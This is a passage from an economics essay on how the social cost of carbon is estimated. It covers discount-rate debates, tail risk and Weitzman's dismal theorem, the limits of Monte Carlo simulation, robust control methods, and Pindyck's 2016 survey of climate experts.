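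Pindyck is just as skeptical of the argument that ethics requires a ρ of zero. He imagines John, who saves a tenth of his income toward college for grandchildren who don't exist yet, and Jane, who earns the same and spends it all on cars, boats and wine. Many people would call John more ethical, but Pindyck thinks they would be expressing their own values, and that economists have nothing to add. He therefore calls ρ a "policy parameter", a choice for policymakers. They could even choose a negative value if they believed that human character was improving and that their great-grandchildren deserved more weight than themselves.

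### How much damage matters at a fixed rate

Pindyck is right that the discount rate has a very large effect, but he goes too far in calling the model almost a distraction. Calculating a price also requires an estimate of how much money people will lose and when, and the $11 and $200 that he assigns to different ethical views both came from IAMs.

Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about more than discounting. Pindyck wrote in his 2013 article that Stern's assumptions about warming, damage and the cost of cutting emissions were also mostly outside the usual range. He said Stern would have found a low SCC with Nordhaus's assumptions on all of these points, which is a weaker claim than saying Nordhaus's discount rate alone would have produced one.

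A table by the US National Research Council, which Metcalf and Stock reprint, separates the two influences. The council surveyed the literature in 2009 and gave these indicative values of the SCC:

| Discount rate | Relatively low damage | Higher damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent | $10 | $100 |
| 3 percent | $3 | $30 |
| 4.5 percent | $1 | $10 |

Lowering the rate from 4.5 to 1.5 percent multiplies the SCC by ten, and so does moving from low to higher damage. The council offered these figures only as orders of magnitude, but they suggest that damage matters roughly as much as the discount rate. Later work supports the importance of damage. Barrage and Nordhaus more than doubled the SCC in DICE by switching to Howard and Sterner's damage function while keeping the same discounting assumptions. Metcalf and Stock call the differences between the Working Group's three models "particularly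 striking", with FUND consistently giving the lowest damage.

The best evidence for Pindyck's side comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) calculates the SCC with three separate damage models and three discount rates. The first two models, DSCIM and GIVE, add up damage to health, farming and other sectors. The third uses Howard and Sterner's survey. The values below are for a ton emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars.

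| Starting discount rate | DSCIM | GIVE | Howard and Sterner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | $110 | $120 | $120 |
| 2 percent | $190 | $190 | $200 |
| 1.5 percent | $330 | $310 | $370 |

Here, changing the damage model moves the social cost of carbon (SCC) by at most about a fifth, while lowering the discount rate by one percentage point roughly triples it.

The agreement between the models is partly a coincidence, though. For a ton emitted in 2030, at a 2 percent discount rate, DSCIM's estimate includes $179 for health and $4 for agriculture, while GIVE's includes $104 for health and $103 for agriculture. The totals of $233 and $219 are close only because large differences cancel out. The EPA's analysts also left out most damage from extreme weather and tipping points, and they used the version from Howard and Sterner that gives the lowest SCC. A more pessimistic version would have put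 the third column further from the other two.

### A disagreement about ethics or a flaw in the model

A defender of IAMs can accept all these numbers and deny that they count against the models. Two governments that disagree about how much to sacrifice for people in 2150 should put different prices on carbon, so a model should produce a different price for each. The SCC is sensitive to ρ because ρ reflects an ethical judgment that people would disagree about even without a model, and the model calculates the dollar figure that each judgment implies.

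This is a good defense of the equations and of the Working Group's decision to publish a figure for each rate. It doesn't address Pindyck's worry that an official who already favors a strict or lax policy can pick the rate that supports it.

US governments have used discount rates different enough to change the social cost of carbon (SCC) several-fold. From 2017 to 2020 the EPA's default rates were 3 and 7 percent, although the White House budget office had stated in 2015 that 7 percent was not appropriate for effects across generations. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues report in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate* that going from 3 to 7 percent cut the SCC by a factor of seven. New York State lowered its rate from 3 to 2 percent and raised its SCC from $40 to $125.

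Giving up integrated assessment models would not remove the problem, because any comparison of costs now with benefits later needs a discount rate. Pindyck admits that this applies to his own proposal to ask experts about catastrophes, though the average social cost of carbon he later obtained from experts is less sensitive to the rate.

### Surveys of economists and philosophers

The choice of rate would matter less if specialists agreed on one. Metcalf and Stock thought research might narrow the Working Group's range of 2.5 to 5 percent, but they did not expect the dispute to end soon.

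To measure the disagreement, Drupp and colleagues wrote in 2014 to 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals, and 185 answered at least some of the numerical questions. The economists recommended rates from 0 to 10 percent for public projects that affect later generations, with a median of 2 percent and a mean of 2.27 percent. Drupp and colleagues also asked for the lowest and highest rates each economist would be comfortable recommending. Seventy-seven percent gave a range that included 2 percent, 58 percent gave one that included Stern's 1.4 percent, and 31 percent gave one that included Nordhaus's 4.5 percent.

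For 92 percent of the economists, the acceptable range included at least one rate between 1 and 3 percent. That agreement still leaves a wide range of valuations, because $100 of damage in a century is worth $37 today at 1 percent and $5.20 at 3 percent. The economists agreed even less about ρ. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent, and one respondent chose 8 percent.

Nesje and colleagues later put the same questions to philosophers who had written on discounting. The philosophers' mean rate was also 2.27 percent, their median was 2.4 percent, and all but one of those who gave a range accepted 2 percent. Their median ρ was zero, and many rejected adding up discounted utilities altogether. Only 15 philosophers gave any numbers, so the close match may be partly luck, but it suggests that people can agree on a rate without first agreeing on the ethics. When Nesje and colleagues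 put either group's median views into an updated version of DICE, the SCC for 2020 was slightly above $200.

### Why uncertainty lowers the rate

Most of the economists did not take their recommended rate straight from the Ramsey rule. Drupp and colleagues calculated the rate the rule would give with each respondent's own values of ρ, η and g. The mean was 3.48 percent, more than a percentage point above the mean recommendation, and the calculated and recommended rates matched for only 36 respondents.

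One reason is that nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. If growth varies randomly from year to year, with a standard deviation of σ, the rule becomes

R = ρ + ηg − ½η(η + 1)σ²

The last term represents caution, since people have a reason to save more when the future is uncertain. If η is 2 and σ is 3.6 percent, it lowers the rate by only 0.4 percentage points. That is too little to explain most of the economists' answers, and some of them gave other reasons, such as the growing scarcity of nature.

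The effect is much larger if the uncertainty lasts. Suppose the right rate for the next century is either 1 percent or 5 percent, with equal probability. The $100 of damage is then worth either $37 or $0.76 today, and the average is about $19. A constant rate of 1.7 percent gives the same result, although the average of the two rates is 3 percent. The low rate accounts for nearly all of the average value because the high rate reduces the damage's present value to almost nothing, and its share grows the further ahead the damage lies. This uncertainty therefore justifies a rate that declines over time, even for someone with no view about ρ.

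### The EPA's move to 2 percent

In 2023 the EPA adopted discount rates that decline over time. Its three versions start near 1.5, 2 and 2.5 percent, and averaging over the damage models gave SCC estimates of $340, $190 and $120 respectively for 2020. The government has since withdrawn these figures.

The lower rate accounts for only part of the rise from the Working Group's $42. At a 2.5 percent discount rate, the old estimate was $62 in 2007 dollars, or about $76 in 2020 dollars, and the new one was $120. Updated models and declining rates therefore raised the SCC by almost 60 percent with the same starting rate. Lowering that rate from 2.5 to 2 percent raised the SCC by almost 60 percent again.

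Like Nordhaus, the EPA relied on market data. The old central rate of 3 percent had roughly matched the return on long-term US government bonds in the decades before 2003, but interest rates had since fallen. From 1991 to 2020, ten-year bonds returned between 1.55 and 1.98 percent a year after inflation, depending on how the analysts measured expected inflation. The agency also cited three surveys of economists, one by Pindyck, with a median rate of 2 percent.

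When the analysts fitted the Ramsey rule to the version of the discount rate that starts at 1.5 percent, they got a ρ of 0.01 percent and an η of 1.02, almost the same values Stern chose for ethical reasons. In 2015 Pindyck could treat market rates as the case for an SCC of about $11, but the EPA later used them to support one of $190.

The discount rate still depends heavily on which market an analyst uses. Shares return more than government bonds, and Pindyck's market rate of 5 percent was well above what safe bonds paid. Metcalf and Stock argue for a rate below the return on shares because cutting emissions, like insurance, protects people against the worst outcomes. The argument is weaker if climate damage is largest in futures where people are rich and can bear it more easily. The EPA's analysts allowed for this by simulating growth and damage together and discounting more heavily in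 the futures with faster growth. They also assumed that the long fall in interest rates would last. If it reversed, the same method would produce a higher discount rate and a lower SCC.

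## Tail probabilities and the limits of simulation

A high carbon price can result from a low discount rate or from a small chance of an enormous loss, which matters even at the rates investors use. Suppose the world economy grows by 2 percent a year, making it about seven times as large in a century. At a discount rate of 5 percent, losing 3 percent of output a century from now is equivalent to losing 0.17 percent of output today, and losing half of it is equivalent to losing 2.8 percent. A one-in-ten chance of the larger loss therefore matters more than the certainty of the smaller one. The curvature of utility widens the gap. If η is 2, halving people's consumption reduces their welfare about 32 times as much as a 3 percent cut does, although the dollar loss is only 17 times as large.

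Pindyck's earlier work shows that moderate climate outcomes alone do not justify a strict policy. *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2009) estimated people's willingness to pay, the share of consumption they would give up to keep warming below a chosen limit. It used gamma distributions for warming and its economic impact. These have thin tails, so the probability of an outcome falls quickly as it becomes more extreme. Willingness to pay was below 2 percent in most cases, enough to support a moderate policy but not a strict one. *The Climate Policy Dilemma* (Pindyck 2012) concluded that the case for strict cuts has to rest on the possibility of a catastrophe.

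Pindyck defines a catastrophe as a very large fall in human welfare, so even a modest rise in temperature would count if it did enough harm. Estimating the risk therefore requires a probability for each amount of warming and a probability for the harm that would follow. Models use a damage function to estimate the harm, but nobody has evidence for that function at high temperatures. Physics is more useful for estimating the warming, but it also explains why the uncertainty is so hard to remove.

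### Why high warming is hard to rule out

With no feedbacks, doubling the CO2 in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. But warming changes the climate in ways that cause more warming. Warmer air, for example, holds more water vapor, which traps heat. If each degree of warming leads to a further f degrees, and those lead to f times as much again, the total is

1.2 × (1 + f + f² + f³ + …) = 1.2 / (1 − f)

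Climate scientists write the general formula as λ₀/(1 − f), where λ₀ is the warming without feedbacks and f is the feedback factor.

| Feedback factor f | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 °C |
| 0.5 | 2.4 °C |
| 0.6 | 3.0 °C |
| 0.7 | 4.0 °C |
| 0.8 | 6.0 °C |
| 0.9 | 12.0 °C |
| 0.95 | 24.0 °C |

Raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.6 °C, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 6 °C. Errors of equal size in either direction therefore have unequal effects, so the distribution of climate sensitivity has a long upper tail even if the uncertainty about f is symmetric. In 2007 the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker showed that for small errors, the standard deviation of climate sensitivity is roughly λ₀σ/(1 − f)², where σ is the standard deviation of f. If σ is 0.05, the standard deviation of climate sensitivity is about 0.4 °C when f is 0.6 and 1.5 °C when f is 0.8. The approximation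 breaks down as f approaches 1, where it would imply infinite warming.

Roe and Baker assumed that f follows a normal distribution. The resulting distribution of climate sensitivity has a fat tail, which means that the probability of extreme values declines more slowly than exponentially. Pindyck objects that nobody knows whether f follows a normal distribution, or what its mean and standard deviation are.

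For decades, research did not narrow the estimated range of climate sensitivity. In 2007 the IPCC judged that climate sensitivity had about a two-in-three chance of lying between 2 and 4.5 °C. Across the 22 studies it drew on, the 95th percentile averaged about 7 °C. The IPCC's 2013 report widened the range to 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Cai (2020) notes in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* that the meteorologist Jule Charney had given the same range in 1979. In 2015 Pindyck expected the strength of the climate feedbacks to remain unknown for the foreseeable future.

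The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report then narrowed the likely range of climate sensitivity to 2.5 to 4 °C in 2021, with a best estimate of 3 °C. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, still uses these figures. If f follows a normal distribution and the IPCC's range covers its middle 66 percent, the 2007 range implies roughly a 7 percent chance of a sensitivity above 7 °C and a 4 percent chance of one above 10 °C. The 2021 range implies roughly 1 percent and 0.2 percent. Pindyck was therefore too pessimistic about what climate scientists could learn. But the new range describes the middle of the distribution, and these tail probabilities depend on the assumption of normality as well as on the evidence.

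### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman argued that ignorance about the tail could matter more than anything else in the calculation, including the discount rate. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considered a society that consumes 1 unit today and an uncertain amount C in about two centuries. One extra unit delivered with certainty at the later date is worth

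M = β × E[C^(−η)]

today, where β is the discount for time alone and E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. C^(−η) is the value of an extra unit to people who consume C. If η is 2, this value is 1 at today's level of consumption, 100 after a fall of 90 percent and 10,000 after a fall of 99 percent.

If the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, very low consumption is so improbable that M stays finite. In practice, analysts estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations. Allowing for error in that estimate replaces the normal distribution with a Student-t distribution, which looks much the same in the middle but has fat tails. The chance of a result at least six standard deviations below the mean is about one in a billion under a normal distribution, but about one in 1,100 if analysts have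 estimated the standard deviation from only five observations.

M is finite only if the probability of a collapse falls faster with its size than the value of an extra unit of consumption rises. Let y be the size of the collapse, measured as −ln C. For large y, the probability shrinks like y raised to a fixed negative power, while the value of an extra unit grows like e^(ηy). The exponential eventually overtakes any power, so M is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them makes M finite.

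The theorem applies only when analysts must infer the spread of outcomes from finite data and lack prior knowledge strong enough to rule out an extremely wide spread. It also requires the value of extra consumption to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. If η is above 1, utility itself also falls without limit. The possible loss must have no limit either. A house fire can destroy no more than a family's house, whereas climate change affects the whole world at once.

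An infinite M would mean that society should sacrifice almost everything today to protect the future. Weitzman did not recommend this. He kept M finite by setting a lowest possible level of consumption, D, which depends on how much people would pay to avoid ruin. If η is 2,

D = 1 / (1 + X)

where X measures how people trade consumption against the risk of death. When X is 100, roughly what studies of individual behavior suggest, they would accept a 0.01 percent chance of death in return for 1 percent more consumption. D is then about 0.01. Weitzman thought that X for civilization as a whole should be much larger, and an X of 1,000 puts D at about 0.001. In its formal version, the dismal theorem states that M grows without limit as X does, however much data analysts have.

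A one-in-a-thousand chance of C falling to the floor D adds 10 to the average of C^(−η) when D is 0.01, and 1,000 when D is 0.001. Nobody knows which floor is right, so the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend mainly on a number that analysts chose to keep the result finite.

Weitzman estimated the risk of extreme warming to show that the problem was more than theoretical. He started with a 5 percent chance of a climate sensitivity above 7 °C, which corresponds to a feedback factor f of 0.828. He then added 0.067 to f for the carbon dioxide and methane that a warmer planet would release from soils and permafrost, which raised the sensitivity to more than 11 °C. He settled on a 5 percent chance of more than 10 °C of warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20 °C, but called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

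### How Nordhaus and Pindyck answered

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of distribution matters but found the theorem's conditions too restrictive for many real problems. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, used building codes as an illustration. A regulator sets how far houses must stand from a geological fault by planning for the worst earthquake expected in 100 years, then repeats the analysis for 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. If the safe distance levels off, the problem has an answer, though rare earthquakes may matter a lot. If the distance keeps growing, from 100 meters to 200, 400 and 1,000, there is no best policy, which is the situation the dismal theorem describes.

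That situation arises only if the tail is fat enough. Suppose that the probability of consumption falling below a small fraction c of its normal level is proportional to c^a. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite if a is larger than η, and infinite otherwise. To see which case is more realistic, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1 percent. Wars and swings in commodity prices caused many of the worst falls. His estimates of a ranged from 3.7 to 4.5, and he concluded that the tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply.

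This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nordhaus writes in his draft that η would have to exceed a + 1, but he seems to confuse the exponent of the probability with the exponent of its density. The correct threshold is a. The correction makes little difference for the full sample, but for falls of more than 70 percent the estimate of a was only 2.4, with a wide margin of error, and values of η above 2.4 are common in finance research. A collapsing country can also trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, which would be impossible if the whole world collapsed.

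Nordhaus also challenged Weitzman's temperature figures. Weitzman had averaged the 95th percentiles of separate studies, so a study with ten observations would count as much as one with ten thousand. Combining the studies properly would give a narrower distribution. Nordhaus looked for an upper limit in 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core records. A simple comparison of CO2 and temperature in those records gave a climate sensitivity of about 11 °C, which is too high because warming also released CO2. He suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12 °C. Weitzman had anticipated this type of reply. A limit on temperature does not limit the harm, because nobody knows what 12 °C of warming would do.

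Nordhaus's objection to the utility function is harder to answer. Suppose an asteroid might wipe out humanity, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should pay even if the probability of a collision is 10^(−1,000,000). No society behaves like that or has reason to. Nordhaus also noted that the theorem doesn't include policy. If nothing could deflect the worst asteroids, they should not affect the choice of policy, however terrible they were. Similarly, a climate catastrophe raises the social cost of carbon only to the extent that emissions make it more likely or more severe.

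Pindyck reached a similar conclusion about the utility function, although he agreed with Weitzman that the distributions are probably fat-tailed. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), he argued that the value of extra consumption cannot sensibly rise without limit. If it did, he observed, a fat tail would imply giving up close to 100 percent of GDP to reduce emissions. With a limit, the expected value is finite even if the tail is fat, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify a stricter policy than a fat-tailed one.

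An example shows how that can happen. In one possible future, people face a 20 percent chance of losing a quarter of their consumption and otherwise lose nothing. In another, they face a 1.4 percent chance of losing 90 percent and otherwise lose 3.8 percent. Both futures have an average loss of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The last two rows give the share of consumption people would give up to avoid each risk if η is 2. The last row also assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising once consumption has fallen by a quarter.

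| | Likelier, moderate loss | Rarer, extreme loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 5% | 5% |
| Standard deviation | 10 points | 10 points |
| Willingness to pay, no limit | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| Willingness to pay, with limit | 6.3% | 5.6% |

The limit reverses the ranking only because it is very low. With a higher limit, people would still pay more to avoid the rare disaster. Pindyck's argument therefore removes the infinity, but the answer still depends on a limit that someone has to choose, much as it did with Weitzman's floor. Weitzman (2011) was more committed to the basic ideas about fat tails than to the technical details. Nordhaus still considered the theorem a useful warning. He found no "loaded gun" in the climate evidence but listed other dangers that deserved the same attention, including financial meltdowns, asteroids and "robotic enslavement".

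### What Monte Carlo simulation can add

Modelers often respond to uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. They run a model thousands of times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from probability distributions they have chosen. Jones also uses this method for AI risk. The Interagency Working Group fitted Roe and Baker's distribution to the IPCC's 2007 figures and drew climate sensitivity from it in all three of its models. It used the results to calculate both its average estimates of the social cost of carbon and its 95th-percentile estimate.

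Pindyck says that this exercise "would buy us nothing". His first reason is that nobody knows which distributions to draw from, and matching the mean and variance is not enough. When he adjusted three plausible distributions for warming (the gamma, the Fréchet, and Roe and Baker's) to have the same mean and variance, they gave very different values for willingness to pay. The two futures in the table above differ in the same way. Without a limit on the value of consumption, people would pay more than twice as much to avoid the second as to avoid the first.

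The second reason is that the equations are also unknown. Drawing a coefficient at random cannot correct a damage function that has the wrong shape. Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern made a related complaint to The Intercept, saying that extreme climate events are a real risk but that nobody can act as if their probabilities were known.

A simulation with 10,000 draws has a 99 percent chance of missing a one-in-a-million outcome, which matters if that outcome is bad enough to dominate the average. Weitzman therefore thought a credible simulation would have to include losses of 99 percent of consumption or more, which no climate model at the time did.

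Modelers can also go wrong when they use simulations to find the best policy. Suppose climate sensitivity is either 2 or 6 °C. One run finds the best policy for a planner who knows it is 2, and another finds the best policy for a planner who knows it is 6. The average of those policies may not be right for a planner who doesn't know, and Cai warns that it can be badly biased. The Working Group largely avoided this problem because it calculated the harm from an extra ton along fixed emissions scenarios instead of searching for the best policy.

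Pindyck expected Metcalf, Stock and John Weyant, a specialist in energy modeling at Stanford University, to find his view of the models too harsh. Weyant replied in 2017 that the uncertainty lies in the science more than in the models. This is a good answer about climate sensitivity, because the feedback factor would be just as uncertain if nobody had built an IAM, and anyone setting a carbon price another way would still have to deal with it. The answer is weaker for damage at high temperatures, where modelers supply an equation because there is hardly any science to represent.

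Some evidence supports Weyant. In 2018 Gillingham and colleagues compared six IAMs and found that uncertainty about inputs affected key results more than the differences between the models did. But models can produce similar results because their developers made similar assumptions. Moore and colleagues later surveyed published estimates from a wider range of model structures and found that the choice of model mattered about as much as the discount rate.

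A Monte Carlo simulation can show which inputs affect the result most and how well a conclusion holds up when they change, so it is too strong to say that simulation tells us "nothing". Pindyck's own comparison of three distributions is informative in this way. His criticism applies fully when someone presents the average or the 95th percentile as a measured probability.

### Methods for unknown probabilities

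Cai (2025) reviews several methods that go beyond drawing inputs from a single set of distributions. The simplest is to run several models and look for conclusions they share. This requires no probabilities, but the models often imply such different policies that they share no conclusion.

A second approach puts risk inside the model, so that the planner has to decide before knowing what will happen. Cai, Kenneth Judd and Thomas Lontzek did this with DICE, which normally assumes a known future. In their version, DSICE, economic growth varies at random and part of the climate system may pass a tipping point. The probability of tipping in a given year is

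p = 1 − e^(−b(T − T₀))

where T is the temperature, T₀ is the temperature below which tipping cannot occur, and b sets how fast the risk rises above it. DSICE also separates people's dislike of risk from their dislike of uneven consumption over time, which η combines in the standard model.

The risk of tipping raises the social cost of carbon well above its level in ordinary DICE. If the climate passes the tipping point, that cost drops at once, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent the tipping. In a later version with five tipping points that affect one another, including the loss of the Greenland ice sheet and dieback of the Amazon rainforest, the initial social cost of carbon was nearly eight times as high as without them.

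DSICE therefore includes the catastrophes that IAMs were accused of ignoring, but it does not resolve the complaint that nobody knows their probabilities. Its tipping risk is based on the judgments of climate scientists, and the economic damage from tipping is an assumption. The model also limits the random shocks to growth, partly to keep the averages finite and partly to prevent extreme events from dominating the results. Weitzman had warned that this kind of cutoff can determine the results.

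Other methods can be used to choose a policy without assigning a probability to each possibility. The max-min method is to choose the policy with the best worst case, which is often an extremely cautious one. Minimizing the maximum regret, as Rennels and colleagues did with their 100 models, usually leads to a less cautious policy. Iverson applied regret minimization to DICE in 2012, with climate sensitivity and the damage coefficient among the unknowns.

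Robust control takes a middle course. The planner starts with a best guess at the probabilities but does not fully trust it, and so gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, two American economists, developed the version most common in climate economics. In its basic form, welfare from this year on is

V = u + β × [−θ ln E(e^(−V′/θ))]

where u is this year's utility, V′ is welfare from next year on, and θ measures how far the planner trusts the best guess. When θ is very large, the expression in brackets is the ordinary average of V′. The smaller θ is, the more the bad outcomes count.

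Suppose the best guess is a 99 percent chance that V′ will be 0 and a 1 percent chance that it will be −10. The ordinary average is −0.1. If θ is 5, the expression in brackets is −0.31, and the planner acts as if the probability of the bad outcome were 7 percent. If θ is 2, the planner acts as if that probability were 60 percent. Economists call this extra caution about unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. Cai's 2020 review reports that policymakers are generally ambiguity averse, and that in a study by Millner, Dietz and Heal, stronger ambiguity aversion made cutting emissions more valuable.

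These methods answer part of Pindyck's objection, that modelers choose one probability distribution and treat it as correct. A policy that performs well under many distributions can be worth adopting even if nobody knows which is right. The methods do not help with the missing equations, because a planner can test a policy only against catastrophes someone has thought to include. They also leave the modeler with discretion. In robust control the modeler has to choose θ, and in the example above, lowering it from 5 to 2 makes the planner treat an unlikely disaster as the most likely outcome.

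## Pindyck's alternative of asking experts about catastrophe

Robust control and regret minimization still require a model that links emissions to damage. Pindyck proposed leaving most of that model out. He argued that if the equations in an IAM express the modeler's opinion, economists might as well ask many specialists directly for their opinions, and ask only about the outcomes that matter most for policy.

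In 2015, Pindyck outlined a method that would ask experts for the probability that climate change causes a very large fall in GDP, and for how far emissions must fall to prevent it. The experts would not have to say whether the loss would come from extreme warming with moderate effects or from moderate warming with extreme effects. Dividing the present value of the avoided loss by the tons of emissions avoided gives a rough social cost of carbon (SCC). Pindyck worked out the details in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2018) and tried the method on several hundred experts.

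### An average price per ton

An IAM gives the harm from one more ton of CO2, but no expert can say what one ton will do to the world economy. Pindyck therefore averages over a large program of emission cuts:

S = B / ΔE

B is the present value of the GDP the program saves, and ΔE is the total CO2 it keeps out of the air.

Pindyck illustrates the calculation with an imaginary expert, who gives these probabilities for the loss of world GDP in 50 years if governments adopt no new climate policies:

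| Loss of GDP | None | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 50% | 10% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

The expert sees a 9 percent chance of losing 20 percent of GDP or more, and the average loss is 5.1 percent. If a program of emissions cuts rules out the two worst outcomes and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged, the average loss falls to 2.3 percent, so the program saves 2.8 percent of GDP in year 50.

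For other years, Pindyck assumes that the loss starts at zero and rises toward a maximum:

zₜ = zₘ × (1 − e^(−βt))

Here zₜ is the share of GDP lost in year t, zₘ is the share eventually lost, and β sets how fast the loss approaches that level. In the example the average loss roughly doubles between year 50 and year 150, which makes β about 0.01. The present value of the savings is

B = βY(z₀ − z₁) / [(R − g)(R + β − g)(1 − e^(−50β))]

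where Y is today's world GDP, g is its growth rate, and z₀ and z₁ are the average losses in year 50 without and with the program. With a GDP of $75 trillion, growth of 2 percent and a discount rate of 4 percent, B comes to $89 trillion.

World emissions were about 33 billion tons a year. In the example they would grow by 2 percent a year without the program and fall by 2 percent a year with it. The total reduction is

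ΔE = (m₀ − m₁)Q / [(R − m₀)(R − m₁)]

where Q is current emissions, and m₀ and m₁ are their growth rates without and with the program. This gives 1.1 trillion tons, and $89 trillion divided by 1.1 trillion tons is $81 a ton.

The formula discounts future tons as well as future dollars. Pindyck justifies this by assuming that the inflation-adjusted cost of cutting a ton stays constant, so later cuts cost less in present value. The $81 is the highest constant cost per ton at which the whole program would pay for itself.

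Discounting the tons also makes the result less sensitive to the discount rate, because a higher rate shrinks both B and ΔE.

| Discount rate | Benefit (B) | Tons avoided (ΔE) | Average SCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $712 trillion | 5.87 trillion | $121 |
| 3% | $267 trillion | 2.64 trillion | $101 |
| 4% | $89 trillion | 1.10 trillion | $81 |
| 6% | $26.7 trillion | 0.41 trillion | $65 |

When the discount rate rises from 2.5 to 6 percent, the benefit falls by 96 percent but the price falls by less than half. By contrast, the Interagency Working Group's SCC for 2020 fell by four-fifths when the rate rose from 2.5 to 5 percent. Pindyck sees another advantage in an average price, which is that it can guide policy for decades, whereas a tax equal to the harm from one more ton of emissions would have to keep changing as that harm grows.

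The method avoids a damage function, but its formula for zₜ can give impossible results because it does not cap losses at 100 percent of GDP. In the example, a loss of half of GDP in year 50 grows to all of GDP by year 155 and exceeds it afterward. This matters little at a 4 percent discount rate, because only about 12 percent of the benefit arises that late, but it matters much more at the lower rates that many experts prefer.

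The price also depends on the cuts bringing the chance of a loss of 20 percent or more close to zero. If they only halved that chance, the benefit would halve as well, and the price would be about $40. Pindyck acknowledges that cuts of any size might fail to bring the chance near zero. None could if climate sensitivity turns out to be very high, because past emissions alone might then cause severe damage.

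### The 2016 survey

To find experts, Pindyck searched Web of Science, an index of research publications, for work on climate change from the previous ten years. He took the most cited tenth of the publications in each of five research areas and looked up the authors' email addresses. In the spring of 2016 he contacted 6,833 people, and about 1,000 replied. Many skipped questions or gave answers he could not interpret, such as probabilities that rose with the size of the loss. About 9 percent of the people he contacted gave usable answers.

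The questionnaire took about ten minutes. Pindyck asked for the probability that climate change would reduce world GDP in 2066 by at least 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent if governments took no further steps. For comparison, he noted that US GDP fell by 25 percent in the Great Depression and that Japan lost more than half of its GDP by the end of the Second World War. He also asked what growth rate of emissions would bring the probability of a 20 percent loss near zero, and what discount rate to use. He chose 20 percent after early tests, in which some people thought a 10 percent loss was too likely to prevent and others thought a 50 percent loss was too speculative.

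Pindyck calculated the SCC in two ways. He first worked out a separate figure for each of 386 respondents, using a 3 percent discount rate for everyone. The average was $291 a ton overall, $174 for economists and $316 for climate scientists.

He then fitted a single probability curve to all the answers from a group and used the group's average discount rate. He repeated this with three types of curve, from the thin-tailed gamma to the fat-tailed Fréchet.

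| Respondents | Number | Gamma | Lognormal | Fréchet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, without the most extreme answers | 534 | $209 | $278 | $295 |
| Economists | 157 | $149 | $262 | $348 |
| Climate scientists | 307 | $200 | $260 | $270 |
| More confident respondents | 230 | $108 | $135 | $138 |
| All, with stricter trimming | 409 | $147 | $217 | $243 |
| More confident, with stricter trimming | 212 | $67 | $84 | $86 |

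The estimates for the whole group are high because the respondents considered catastrophe a serious possibility. The fitted curves imply a 26 percent chance that climate change will cost at least 20 percent of GDP by 2066. All three curves fit the answers about equally well, so the survey cannot show whether the tail is fat or thin.

The difference between economists ($174) and climate scientists ($316) is less firm than it looks. In the group estimates, the economists' figure is lower than the climate scientists' with the gamma curve, about the same with the lognormal and higher with the Fréchet.

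The "more confident" respondents rated their confidence in their own probabilities at 3 or more on a scale from 1 to 5, so they were not necessarily very sure. The losses they thought most likely were about the same as other people's, but they gave lower probabilities to extreme losses. Their answers also imply that damage levels off sooner, which lowers the estimate further.

The group results depend heavily on the long-run formula. The average answers imply a β of 0.0024 and a discount rate of 2.9 percent. With the gamma curve, a program that saves 7 percent of GDP in 2066 eventually saves 62 percent, and about 60 percent of the benefit behind the $209 figure comes from what Pindyck's equation projects after 2150, the last year he asked about.

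Pindyck refused to name a single SCC, or even a narrow range. He thought a reader who gives more weight to economists and confident respondents, and discards extreme answers, should choose about $80, while one who treats all respondents equally should choose about $200. But he concluded that both figures were well above the government's estimate of roughly $40.

The two figures measure slightly different things. The government estimated the harm from one ton emitted in a particular year, while Pindyck averaged the harm over all the tons a program would avoid, now and in the future. Because an extra ton does more harm the later it is emitted, an average that includes later tons should exceed the figure for a ton emitted today, even if both calculations assume the same damage. Some of the gap may come from this difference rather than from greater pessimism among the experts.

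### Disagreement at a fixed discount rate

The survey found wide disagreement, although Pindyck had predicted in 2015 that it would be "relatively easy" for climate scientists and economists to agree on answers, or at least on a range. About a third of the individual SCCs were below $100, many others were between $100 and $700, and a few exceeded $1,000, with the highest at $1,800. Every figure used the same 3 percent discount rate, so differences in discounting cannot explain the spread. Respondents disagreed about the damage itself, and their estimates of the most likely loss in 2066 ranged from 2 to 30 percent of GDP.

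Pindyck regards the disagreement as informative. If specialists differ this much, nobody knows enough to justify a model's single central estimate. This is a reasonable criticism of the models, but it applies equally to a single figure drawn from the survey, which showed how little several hundred people agreed but did not make any of them better informed.

Some of the spread may also reflect how hard people find it to put numbers on their beliefs. Careless answers tend to raise the average, because someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance can easily overstate it by 20 points but can't understate it by more than 2.

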